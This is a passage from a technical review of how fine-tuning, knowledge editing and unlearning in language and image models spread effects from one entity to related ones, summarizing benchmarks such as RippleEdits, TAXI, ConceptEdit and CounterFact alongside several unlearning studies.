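The proof assumes squared error, smoothly changing gradients and weights that stay near their starting point. Its guarantee weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because one direction with little effect on the test inputs is enough to make γ small, and it may be very weak for a set of 500 questions. The proof also does not show which way the answers will change, so Osterby's could become kinder and still count as spillover.

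Awasthi and colleagues tested their account on a linear model and small neural networks, using artificial data, and found that spillover rose with overlap. In a network with one attention layer, penalizing weight movement reduced it substantially, but spillover remained large when overlap was high.

In another experiment, test inputs farther from the training inputs showed more spillover, which the paper presents as evidence that distance doesn't explain spillover. But the design guaranteed this result for the linear model. The researchers moved the test inputs away by making them larger, and doubling an input to a linear model doubles the change that training causes in its output.

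The language-model results on weight penalties are consistent. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized distance from an earlier version of the weights, the loss of old facts stayed near 10 points, and a stronger penalty reduced it only by interfering with learning the new facts. Penalizing changes in the model's *outputs* worked much better, reducing the loss from about 15 points to 2 in their main experiment, on real facts, with little effect on learning.

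### How networks learn categories

In the linear example, coffee makers had a part in common by assumption. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show how a network can learn such common parts from data. They study *deep linear networks*, which multiply the input by one matrix of weights to get a hidden vector, then multiply that vector by a second matrix to get the output. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties.

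The theory breaks the table of items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength called a *singular value*. If the network starts with very small weights, the time it takes to learn a pattern is roughly

t = (τ ÷ s) × ln(s ÷ ε)

where s is the singular value, ε is the tiny strength with which the pattern starts, and τ sets the unit of time. Stronger patterns are learned sooner, and in data arranged like a family tree, broad distinctions are the stronger ones.

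For example, a network might learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying. The pattern shared by all four has a singular value of 2.6, compared with 1.7 for the distinction between animals and plants and 1 for the distinction between the canary and the salmon. With ε at 0.001, the network learns these patterns after about 3.0, 4.3 and 6.9 units of time.

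Between the last two times, the network treats the canary and the salmon alike, and its output for "can fly" is about 0.5 for both. This error about salmon appears in no training example, and the network later corrects it. Saxe and colleagues compare it to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. Networks with a single matrix never go through this phase, because they learn all the patterns at about the same time.

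The theory also covers the case closest to fine-tuning, in which a trained network learns that a familiar item i has a new property. If only the weights from the hidden vector to that property change, the network's prediction for another item j is

prediction for j = (hⱼ · hᵢ) ÷ (hᵢ · hᵢ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two items' hidden vectors. With the vectors from the coffee-maker example, this again gives 0.6. Early in training, all the hidden vectors are alike and a new property spreads widely. As the network learns finer distinctions, it extends the property to fewer and fewer items, much as older children generalize more narrowly than younger ones.

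This suggests that a language model with more finely separated representations of brands should spread a new behavior less from one brand to others. The rule that networks learn broad patterns first is harder to apply, because Saxe and colleagues derive it for a network that starts with almost no knowledge, while fine-tuning starts with a model that already distinguishes many categories.

### One mechanism for inference and hallucination

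Overlap can also form while a model is learning new facts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, study this through out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from training facts that are not in the prompt. They trained five language models on facts about invented people, each of whom lived in one of five cities. For 20% of the people, the training data also gave the language they spoke, which depended on their city. They then tested whether the models could supply the language for everyone else.

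The researchers repeated the experiment with cities paired with the wrong languages, and with other arbitrary associations, such as between a person's country and the programming language they used. They scored each model by the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 means first place. All five models scored between 0 and 0.13 with the real languages, while scores ranged from 0.15 to 4.55 with the arbitrary associations.

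Huang and colleagues conclude that the same ability produces useful inferences when two facts are really connected and hallucinations when they are not. Some results support this strongly. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.19 with the wrong languages, so it had clearly learned the false rule. A model that had learned only that the answer was one of the five languages, and picked among them at random, would score about 2 on that test. Mistral-7B scored 2.10 and Qwen-2-7B scored 4.55, which is no better, so neither result is good evidence that the model learned the false pairs.

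To explain the effect, the researchers analyzed a network with a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model combine information from different words. The layer multiplies two of its weight matrices, the output and value matrices. The researchers trained one version with these matrices kept separate and another with their product as a single matrix. Both versions can represent the same functions, and both fit the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices inferred the missing facts.

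In the proof, this difference comes from which solution gradient descent reaches when many fit the data. Training the product directly tends to produce a small *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Every nonzero entry adds to this norm, so the weights linking a new resident of Paris to particular languages stay at zero. Training two matrices tends to produce a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values, which is usually low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm then reuses the pattern for other Parisians, including the link to French.

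The proof also gives a minimum for the margin, which is how far the score of the inferred answer exceeds that of any wrong answer:

margin ≥ the smaller of √(m_train ÷ m_test) and 1

For each city, m_train is the number of people whose language appears in training, and m_test is the number whose language does not. If 20% of the people have a language that appears in training, the minimum margin for the other people's languages is √(20 ÷ 80) = 0.5, compared with a minimum of 1 for facts in the training data. The formula does not depend on whether living in a city causes people to speak its language.

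This result shows that the linear example leaves out overlap created by training. The invented names start with nothing in common, so a model with fixed, orthogonal vectors for them would not carry anything it learned about one name over to another. Training two matrices creates overlap by giving similar internal representations to people who live in the same city. By analogy, if the training data also taught a model that Tarrow and an unfamiliar brand had the same owner, hostility might spread between them as a result. However, the proof covers only a one-layer network with simplified attention, and it assumes that some people in each city appear with both facts.

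### Category membership and similarity

Overlap theories treat a category as a group of similar things, whereas Bayesian theories treat it as a set with definite members. Their predictions differ for a penguin, which is a bird but not a typical one, and for a bee, which has wings but is not a bird. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra used such cases to test which view better describes language models.

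They asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The invented word kept the models from relying on known facts. The 4,032 noun pairs matched each category with both members and non-members, some with high similarity to the category and some with low. Similarity was measured in two ways, one based on text and the other on people's judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. By the second measure, a bee was closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin was (0.82).

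On the pairs chosen with the human-based measure, the models' answers matched category membership 79% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their tendency to say yes also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68. The models leaned more toward yes for similar non-members than for dissimilar ones, but all except Llama-3-8B still leaned toward no on average for the similar ones. Category membership therefore affected the answers beyond what these similarity measures captured.

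The researchers also searched the models' internal activity for a part that seemed to encode whether one noun was a kind of the other, replaced its value with the value from a different question, and checked whether the answer changed as expected. This worked in 80% to 85% of cases on a balanced set of pairs, but in only 63% to 67% on a harder set of dissimilar members and similar non-members. The text-based measure dropped by only 3 to 5 percentage points between the two sets. The part that encoded membership also carried information about similarity, and the paper describes the two as entangled.

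This result does not rule out the gradient account, because a model's gradients may overlap more for "bird" and "penguin" than human judgments suggest. The experiment also tested inheritance, with the property stated in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning on Tarrow tests induction through changes in the weights.

### What the models leave out

The gradient formula is symmetric, since K(x′, x) and K(x, x′) have the same size. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) observes that the model therefore learns exactly as much about one example from another as it does in the reverse direction. Inheritance and induction are not symmetric. If all birds have a property, robins must have it, but a property of robins may be absent in other birds. The spillover ratio can differ between the two directions when one gradient is longer than the other, but the formula does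 not make that difference follow logic or the typicality effects psychologists have found in people.

Linear models also can't represent some simple conditions. Suppose a prompt's vector is the sum of a part for the brand and a part for the format, and the trainer wants hostility only when Tarrow appears in a request for a star rating. If the model must give a response of 0 to Tarrow in conversation, Osterby in conversation and Osterby in a star rating, its response to Tarrow in a star rating is also 0. The model would need an extra feature for the combination. Saxe and colleagues list context-dependent computation and working out causes among the abilities that their networks lack.

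K also depends on the wording of the prompts and on which weights the trainer allows to change, so it isn't fixed for a given pair of brands. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. When they trained only the other main type of layer, it learned 94% of the new facts and kept 78% accuracy on the old ones, almost the same as when they trained the whole model. A trainer who measured the overlap between Tarrow and Osterby across all the weights could therefore mispredict the result of a run that updated only some of them.

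## Benchmark tests of edited facts

A knowledge edit is a change to a model's weights meant to alter one stored fact. Researchers write the fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, plays for, Paris Saint-Germain), and the edit replaces the object, here with Inter Miami. Researchers can easily study how an edit spreads to other facts because the training signal is a single sentence about one entity, and a database can supply many related facts that should change or stay the same. Most of the work before 2025 used models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters that are now far out of date, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but newer studies find several of the same patterns.

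### How ROME rewrites a fact

Many later studies use Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, as a baseline. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, after searching for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run, to see how much of the lost probability came back.

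Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and little of it from attention.

ROME treats one feed-forward layer as a memory in which a weight matrix W turns a *key* k into a *value* Wk. To find Messi's key, k\*, it averages the layer's activity at the last token of his name over about 50 short random texts that end with the name. Then it searches for a value v\* that makes the model name Inter Miami as his team, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Messi is a". Finally, it changes the weights so that k\* retrieves v\*:

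W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\* · C⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly keys usually point in each direction. The added term is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one.

The formula also shows how far the edit reaches. For another subject with key k, the retrieved value moves in the same direction as Messi's, by this fraction of the distance:

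(k · C⁻¹k\*) ÷ (k\* · C⁻¹k\*)

This is a spillover ratio for a single layer, with the same form as the ratio in the gradient account except that C⁻¹ discounts directions that many keys share. In the linear coffee-maker example, if C is ten times as large along the common direction as along the private ones, the ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13. Using C therefore gives ROME some of the narrowing that a trainer would otherwise get from contrast examples.

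The same design is a weakness within one entity. Each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so Messi's key is the same in "Messi plays for" and "Messi was born in". The edited layer supplies the Inter Miami value for both prompts, and only later layers can distinguish them. A prompt that refers to Messi without naming him, such as "The husband of Antonela Roccuzzo plays for", does not contain his key.

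A successful edit is also weak evidence about where the model originally stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between causal tracing and editing results.

### Which facts should change

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the further changes that an edit implies *ripple effects*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 edits based on recent additions to Wikidata, another 1,000 on randomly sampled entities, and another 1,000 on popular entities, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The table applies the benchmark's six criteria to Messi, using an invented edit about his family for the fifth.

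| Criterion | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The league Messi plays in | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The home city of Messi's team | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The team of Antonela Roccuzzo's husband | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | The team of "Leo Messi" | Yes |
| Preservation | His existing siblings, after an edit that adds another | No |
| Relation specificity | Messi's mother | No |

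The researchers tested three methods that change a model's weights: ROME; MEMIT, which extends ROME to edit many facts at once; and MEND, which trains a second network to modify gradients. They scored only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before editing. Average accuracy across the criteria ranged from 38% to 66%.

They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and beginning the prompt with a sentence that asked the model to imagine the new fact. This in-context method beat ROME by 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model could evidently draw many of the right conclusions when the fact was in its prompt, so a large part of ROME's failure came from how it stored the fact. An edit also gives the model only one sentence to learn from, whereas synthetic documents can spell out a fact's consequences.

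The edits carried over well to other names for the same entity, with at least 87% accuracy in every setting. They did much worse on facts that follow from the edit. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 27% on logical generalization and 38% on each of the compositionality tests. It also scored only 38% on relation specificity, which tests whether facts about the entity that should stay the same do so. The model had answered all of those questions correctly before the edit, so ROME disrupted more than half of those facts.

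Well-known entities were harder to update consistently. ROME's accuracy on logical generalization in GPT-J was 54% for randomly sampled entities but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because editing a popular entity affects more facts.

The researchers also sorted 200 failures for each combination of method and model. After ROME edits, the model still gave the original answer in only 21% to 27% of the failures. In the rest, it gave an evasive answer such as "unknown" or a wrong or irrelevant one. So in most failures the edit did change the model's answer, but not to the correct one, which a count of correct answers would not reveal.

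### Gradient similarity and over-ripple errors

If overlap between gradients determines where training spreads, it should predict which related facts change when one fact is edited. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* tests this with GradSim, the cosine similarity between two gradients. One is the gradient of the probability of the original answer to the edited question, and the other is the corresponding gradient for a related question. The researchers edited facts from RippleEdits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, using ROME and MEMIT. They sampled 50 answers to each related question and measured how much more probable the correct new answer had become. One of their measures is a spillover ratio, which divides this gain in log probability by the gain for the edited fact.

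GradSim's correlation with successful rippling was as high as 0.85. But for facts that should not change, the researchers found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability. Under the gradient account, overlap should disturb those facts too. However, the measure is signed, so disturbances in opposite directions could cancel out. The evidence is also only correlational, because the researchers did not manipulate the overlap to see whether rippling changed.

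The failures are more informative about what the edit attached to. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". When asked what language he speaks, they often answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic", the correct answer after the edit. The paper calls this an *over-ripple error*. For the language question, the gradient for "Syria" was much closer than the gradient for "Arabic" to the gradient for the edited fact. Training on "Syria" therefore raised the word's probability in many contexts that mention DiCaprio, including some where it makes no sense.

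The researchers also edited a bilingual model, Baichuan, in either Chinese or English and asked about the fact in the other language. Accuracy was low, and GradSim was mostly near zero. An edit can therefore be both too broad and too narrow. It produces "Syria" in reply to unrelated questions about DiCaprio, but it does not carry over to the same question in another language. It has attached to a set of similar prompts, which covers only part of what the model knows about the entity.

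Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, paired edits with facts about other entities, including facts from unrelated fields, and measured how far each edit shifted the model's outputs for the paired fact in either direction. Across five editing methods and three models, GradSim correlated with the size of the shift at 0.31 to 0.69. A simpler measure, which compares the internal vectors for the two subjects at a middle layer before any editing, correlated at 0.70 to 0.92.

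Both results are evidence that representations in the unedited model predict spillover. The correlations may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, though, because the researchers chose pairs with a wide range of shifts. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024), the best existing editing method severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts, and edits tended to first disturb facts whose internal vectors were similar to the edited fact's.

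### Moving an entity to a new category

RippleEdits changes facts about individuals, such as a person's team or siblings. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) changes the category a subject belongs to and tests whether the subject inherits the new category's properties. One of its 976 edits turns a cobra into a kind of dog. The model should then pick "barks" over a cobra's usual properties in a multiple-choice question, although barking is not part of the edit. The benchmark covers 41 everyday categories of animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments.

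They edited LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and gave 19 people the same questions. Guessing would score about 0.25.

| Measure | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Gets the properties right | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Properties that should change | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
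| Properties that should stay | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning taught the model little beyond saying that a cobra is a dog. On properties that should change, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as guessing. ROME did clearly better, even though its averages include the 22% of edits that failed to install the new category. The edits that worked may have passed on the new category's properties about as well as the in-context method did.

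The people read a sentence asking them to imagine the new category, so the fairest comparison is with the in-context method, which used nearly the same sentence. The gap between that method's 0.55 and the people's 0.87 reflects how well a small 2023 model reasons from a premise, more than any problem with editing weights. Properties changed slightly more readily for unusual subjects, such as a Pekingese, than for typical ones, such as a Labrador. With ROME, the scores were 0.45 for unusual subjects and 0.40 for typical ones.

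### Changing the category's definition

ConceptEdit, the benchmark in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), changes the definition of a category without editing its members. An edit might give "publisher" the definition of "skyscraper", and the test then checks whether the model still places Victoria University Press in the category "publisher". The benchmark has 452 categories and 8,767 members. Its main measure of inheritance, *instance change*, is the share of members that the model placed in the category before the edit but not afterward, minus the share that it placed there only afterward.

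On LLaMA-2, fine-tuning reproduced the new definition perfectly on the training prompt. When the model wrote definitions in its own words, 366 of the 452 were closer to the new definition than to the old one. Yet instance change was below 1%, so learning to reproduce the definition had almost no effect on what the model classified as a publisher. ROME and MEMIT did best on this model, but they changed only 31% to 36% of memberships, and on Mistral-7B they changed 11% to 17%. Putting the new definition in the prompt, which worked best on the other benchmarks, changed less than 5% on LLaMA-2 and scored −18% on GPT-J, where the model accepted more members than before.

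Some of this resistance is reasonable. If a model has learned a great deal about Victoria University Press, that is much better evidence that it is a publisher than one odd definition is that it isn't. But the pattern of changes does not suggest careful reasoning. Half of the tests took the new definition from a closely related category, and half from a distant one. If the model had checked each member against the new definition, the distant definitions should have removed many more members than the related ones. With ROME on LLaMA-2, they removed 35%, compared with 33% for the related ones.

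Later work made edits one after another without resetting the model. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, used ROME on LLaMA-2 and found that instance change fell from 25% after 20 edits to 12% after 50, 10% after 100 and −9% after 200. By then, the model could reproduce only 10% of the new definitions and scored zero on a reasoning test, so the −9% is better evidence of general damage than of an effect on categories.

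The researchers' own method, PRUNE, shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated weight change. It kept the reasoning score above 70 after 200 edits. As edits accumulated, the instance change was 25%, 8%, 20% and finally 32% at 200 edits, which is too erratic to show that members inherit better with more edits.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer editing methods have fixed some of these problems but barely improved others. AlphaEdit, one of the main ones, confines each change to directions that should not disturb stored knowledge. *SUIT* (2025) reports AlphaEdit's results on 100 RippleEdits edits to popular entities. AlphaEdit scored 100% on aliases and on preservation, 60% on relation specificity, and 48% on the first kind of compositionality. It scored 21% on logical generalization and 0% on the second kind of compositionality, where the question refers to the edited person indirectly,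 through someone or something else. SUIT's own method scored 26% and 0% on those two. *ChainEdit* (2025) also describes logical generalization as the most challenging category.

The zeros fit the account of keys above, because AlphaEdit also stores a fact under the subject's key, and that key is missing when the prompt does not name the subject. Better protection of other facts does not help a model recall the edited fact from an indirect prompt.

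Comparing RippleEdits scores between studies is risky because the benchmark scores only edits that worked. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could score higher than one that succeeds on nearly all edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies the benchmark to models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, averages over as few as 18 edits in some conditions and as many as 99 in others.

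In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEdit on 13 models with up to 123 billion parameters. They arranged facts in economics, physics, history and biology into hierarchies and edited them at the top, middle or bottom. Edits often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, which was the most common of six types of failure after editing, at 35%. The models could learn edits at the bottom almost perfectly, but their performance on edits at the top peaked at a lower level. The paper contradicts itself about where these unwanted changes were worst, naming the higher levels in one passage and the lower levels in another.

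Work on long sequences of edits has made more progress. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, multiply the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a change to it, which preserves the matrix's overall magnitude. They report a 12% improvement in sequential editing over earlier methods, while the model keeps about 96% of its general abilities. They measure whether the edited model gives the new answer, gives it for equivalent prompts, and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. These three measures don't test whether the model also updates other facts that follow from the edited one.

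*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) describes RelEdit, a 2025 benchmark for edits to categories that extends ConceptEdit to reasoning about related categories and their members. The approach that did well on RelEdit stores edits in a memory and adds them to the prompt. On these tests, as on RippleEdits and TAXI, models seem to use a new fact more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when an editing method has written it into their weights.

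### What editing benchmarks say about siblings

Nearly all of these tests concern the edited entity or the members of an edited category. When siblings (other entities in the same category) appear, they usually serve as controls, and any change in the model's answers about them counts as an error. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), for instance, edits who Tim Cook works for and then checks that the model's answer for another Apple executive, Kevan Parekh, stays the same. *UniEdit* (2025) draws its locality tests from facts that share a subject, relation or object with the edit, or from facts about a random entity.

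These controls can still measure sibling spillover. The best early example is CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. For each edit, it includes control prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. If the edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the control prompts are about other physicists. A model fails a control prompt when it assigns the new answer a higher probability than the correct one.

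The table shows how often GPT-J favored the new answer after each edit. The last column gives the spillover ratio, calculated from these figures with the unedited model as the baseline.

| Method | Edited subject | Same subject, reworded | Siblings | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16% | 19% | 17% | |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 97% | 90% | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight change | 100% | 48% | 21% | 0.05 |
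| MEND | 97% | 54% | 46% | 0.36 |
| ROME | 100% | 99% | 21% | 0.05 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on one sentence about one person changed the model's preference almost as much for his siblings as for him. Limiting the size of the weight changes nearly eliminated the effect on his siblings, but it also made the edit fail on about half of the reworded prompts. Only ROME worked on the reworded prompts without spreading much to siblings. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio of the siblings' change to his under fine-tuning was lower, at 0.48, so the spread also depends on the model.

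Fine-tuning might have made the model favor "medicine" everywhere, so a ratio of 0.87 does not establish that it attached the new profession to physicists as a category. The text from the fine-tuned GPT-J was also very repetitive, a sign of general damage. GPT-2 XL provides some evidence against such a broad effect, since on a different set of edits, fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. But the two sets use different measures, and asking the same edited model about other physicists, historians and bridges would allow a much better comparison.

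ROME's low ratio reflects the method's design as much as it reflects how language models work. Its developers count spread to siblings as damage and discount the directions that siblings share. The ratio shows that an editor can confine a change to one entity, while the figure for ordinary fine-tuning is closer to what happens when nobody tries to prevent spread.

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing categories. It describes edits that should apply to a whole visual concept, and tests on images of that concept that the editor never used. But the edit targets the category from the start, so success would not show that a fact about one member had spread to others.

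The major editing benchmarks do not test induction. They mostly use facts such as a footballer's team or a scientist's field, which give a model little reason to conclude anything about someone else. A test of induction would need properties that other members of the same category might plausibly share. For example, researchers could edit a model to say that Labradors lack a certain enzyme, then ask it about poodles, cats and oak trees. Sobotka and colleagues did something similar with invented entities in continued pretraining.

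## Experiments that remove knowledge of one entity

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Developers want it for privacy requests, copyright disputes and dangerous information. The trainer supplies a *forget set*, which covers what the model should lose, and usually a *retain set* of things it should still know. Training then minimizes

forget loss + λ × retain loss

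where λ is the weight given to the retain set. The simplest way to forget is *gradient ascent*, which runs ordinary training backward and makes the correct answers in the forget set less probable. Other methods train the model to refuse, or scramble its internal activity when it reads the forget set.

If a model stored its knowledge of the space shuttle Challenger separately from its knowledge of Columbia, a trainer could remove what it knows about Challenger without affecting what it knows about Columbia. If the two share weights, removing one should damage the other. In the linear coffee-maker example, lowering the response to Tarrow lowers the response to Osterby by 0.6 times as much. Survival is harder to interpret when the retain set includes Columbia, because those examples act as contrast examples. Knowledge of Columbia may then survive because training protected it, even if the model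 never stored it separately.

### How the retain set draws the boundary

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, removed knowledge of the 1986 Challenger disaster from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, then asked the model about progressively less related subjects. The table shows results for two of their six methods. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with a retain set, and JensUn trains the model to refuse. The first row gives the percentage of facts the model gave in response to at least one wording of a question, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

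| Test questions | Before | GradDiff | JensUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disaster | 100 | 16 | 12 |
| The shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Close relatives, such as Columbia | 36 | 14 | 36 |
| More distant topics, such as other space missions | 48 | 19 | 43 |
| Unrelated questions worded like the forget set | 36 | 6 | 24 |
| General knowledge | 86 | 64 | 88 |

JensUn's damage was largely confined to the entity. The model forgot the date of Challenger's first flight along with the disaster, but did as well as before on Columbia and other closely related subjects. The training data explain much of this, since the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set and no examples trained the model to separate the shuttle from the accident. Five of the six methods even made the model fail to identify the first repeated letter in the word "Challenger".

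Peleg and colleagues then used a retain set with questions about the shuttle, its relatives, similar wordings and other uses of the word. GradDiff's average on all retain questions rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model. Four other methods also improved, and one got slightly worse. Better contrast examples reduced the damage to other knowledge for most methods, as both families of theory predict.

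The row for unrelated questions suggests that similar wording could also explain damage to siblings. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) found that removing an entity does the most harm to questions with the same sentence structure as those in the forget set. In an example from *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), removing the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" (an Italian historian) could affect the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?" *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearning suppresses the generic phrasing shared by answers more than it suppresses the names it is supposed to remove. Questions about siblings usually have the same form as questions about the target, so comparing siblings with general knowledge doesn't separate the effect of category from the effect of wording.

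In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) trained on Wikipedia passages instead of questions. They built 100 forget sets from ten topics and applied gradient ascent, with no retain set, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget sets, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics.

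On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points for the target entity, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for other topics. The spillover ratios are therefore 0.39 for the same topic and 0.31 for other topics, so most of the drop within the topic was part of a general drop in accuracy. The ratios are higher, about 0.81 and 0.54, when calculated from log perplexity, the scale Su and colleagues use for a similar measure.

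### Changing how entangled the model is

These experiments varied the data or the algorithm, so they can't isolate the effect of how a model stores its knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, September 2026) held the data and algorithm fixed and varied the model's *entanglement*, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure in the network.

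The researchers pretrained six small models, with 254 million parameters each, on English Wikipedia, planning to remove the models' knowledge of biology afterward. In every layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units as a biology subnetwork. In some training steps, biology articles could change only this subnetwork. The model processed a random tenth of the other articles with the subnetwork switched off, which taught it to work without the subnetwork. The six models were trained this way for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of pretraining.

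The models' internal vectors for biology moved farther from those for other subjects as this share grew, according to three measures of distance. The distance grew most between 40% and 60%.

Wybitul and colleagues then ran three unlearning methods on each model, without giving the methods any information about the subnetwork. They compared the damage at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the model's loss on biology articles. The table compares the most entangled model with the most disentangled ones.

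| Unlearning method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to subjects close to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times higher | About 4 times higher |
| Scrambling internal activity (RMU) | About 4 times higher | No clear difference |
| Moving the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times higher, within overlapping error ranges | Slightly higher, within overlapping error ranges |

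The subjects close to biology were medicine, chemistry and earth science. They are the better stand-in for siblings because the unlearning methods never trained on them and so did nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of them.

This is strong evidence that shared structure causes collateral damage, at least under gradient ascent. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their pretraining method may have changed other properties of the models. They also removed a whole field that made up 3.7% of the training text, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a single shuttle or brand.

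### Removing a concept from an image generator

Also in September 2026, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues studied the same problem in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They recorded the model's internal activity on 50 prompts for each concept. They estimated overlap as the share of a target concept's recordings that lie near a recording of at least one neighboring concept. Two recordings count as near if the distance between them is no more than the median distance between two recordings of the target.

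They also prove that, if images respond smoothly to changes in this activity, reliable removal must disturb other concepts by at least

overlap × (1 − ε) ÷ L

where ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and L is how sharply the images respond.

To test this, they removed each of five targets by four separate methods. They then measured *neighbor preservation*, which is how often the model drew neighboring concepts recognizably after the removal, as a percentage of how often it did so before.

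| Target | Estimated overlap | Neighbor preservation, average of four methods | Some of the neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 0.37 | 65.0 | Cobra, python |
| Fish | 0.52 | 62.0 | Salmon, tuna |
| Tree | 0.63 | 61.7 | Oak, pine |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 61.3 | Monarch, moth |
| Car | 0.83 | 58.8 | Sedan, minivan |

The averages decline steadily, but the correlations within single methods are weaker (−0.2, −0.4, −0.7 and −0.7), and five targets are too few to establish any of them. The choice of method mattered much more, since neighbor preservation for "snake" alone ranged from 25 to 81 across methods.

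Most of these neighbors are also members of the target category. A cobra is a snake, so a model that had lost the concept of a snake should have trouble drawing a cobra. That would show an effect passing from a category to its members, which is little evidence about whether effects spread between members of the same category. The same problem affects the most dramatic result, in which the most aggressive method preserved 32% of the original rate for neighbors of "castle" but only 2% for neighbors of "dog". Castle's neighbors include palaces and cathedrals, while dog's are puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs.

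However, the fall from 65.0 to 58.8 may understate the effect of overlap. Three of the four methods removed "car" much less completely than "snake", and weaker removal should do less damage.

Neighbor preservation also varies by model. One method removed "dog" about equally well from three image generators, with success rates of 75% to 78%, but neighbor preservation was 94 in Stable Diffusion v1.4, 77 in its successor SDXL and 36 in a newer model, FLUX. Wang and colleagues caution that these figures are not strictly comparable because the models draw different kinds of images.

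### Entities that share directions

A network that has to represent more things than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, a paper from November 2026, measure it for pairs of entities. They put each name into the same set of templates and average the model's internal vectors for the name, layer by layer. Because these vectors all point in roughly the same direction, they then *whiten* them:

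h′ = C^(−1/2) × h

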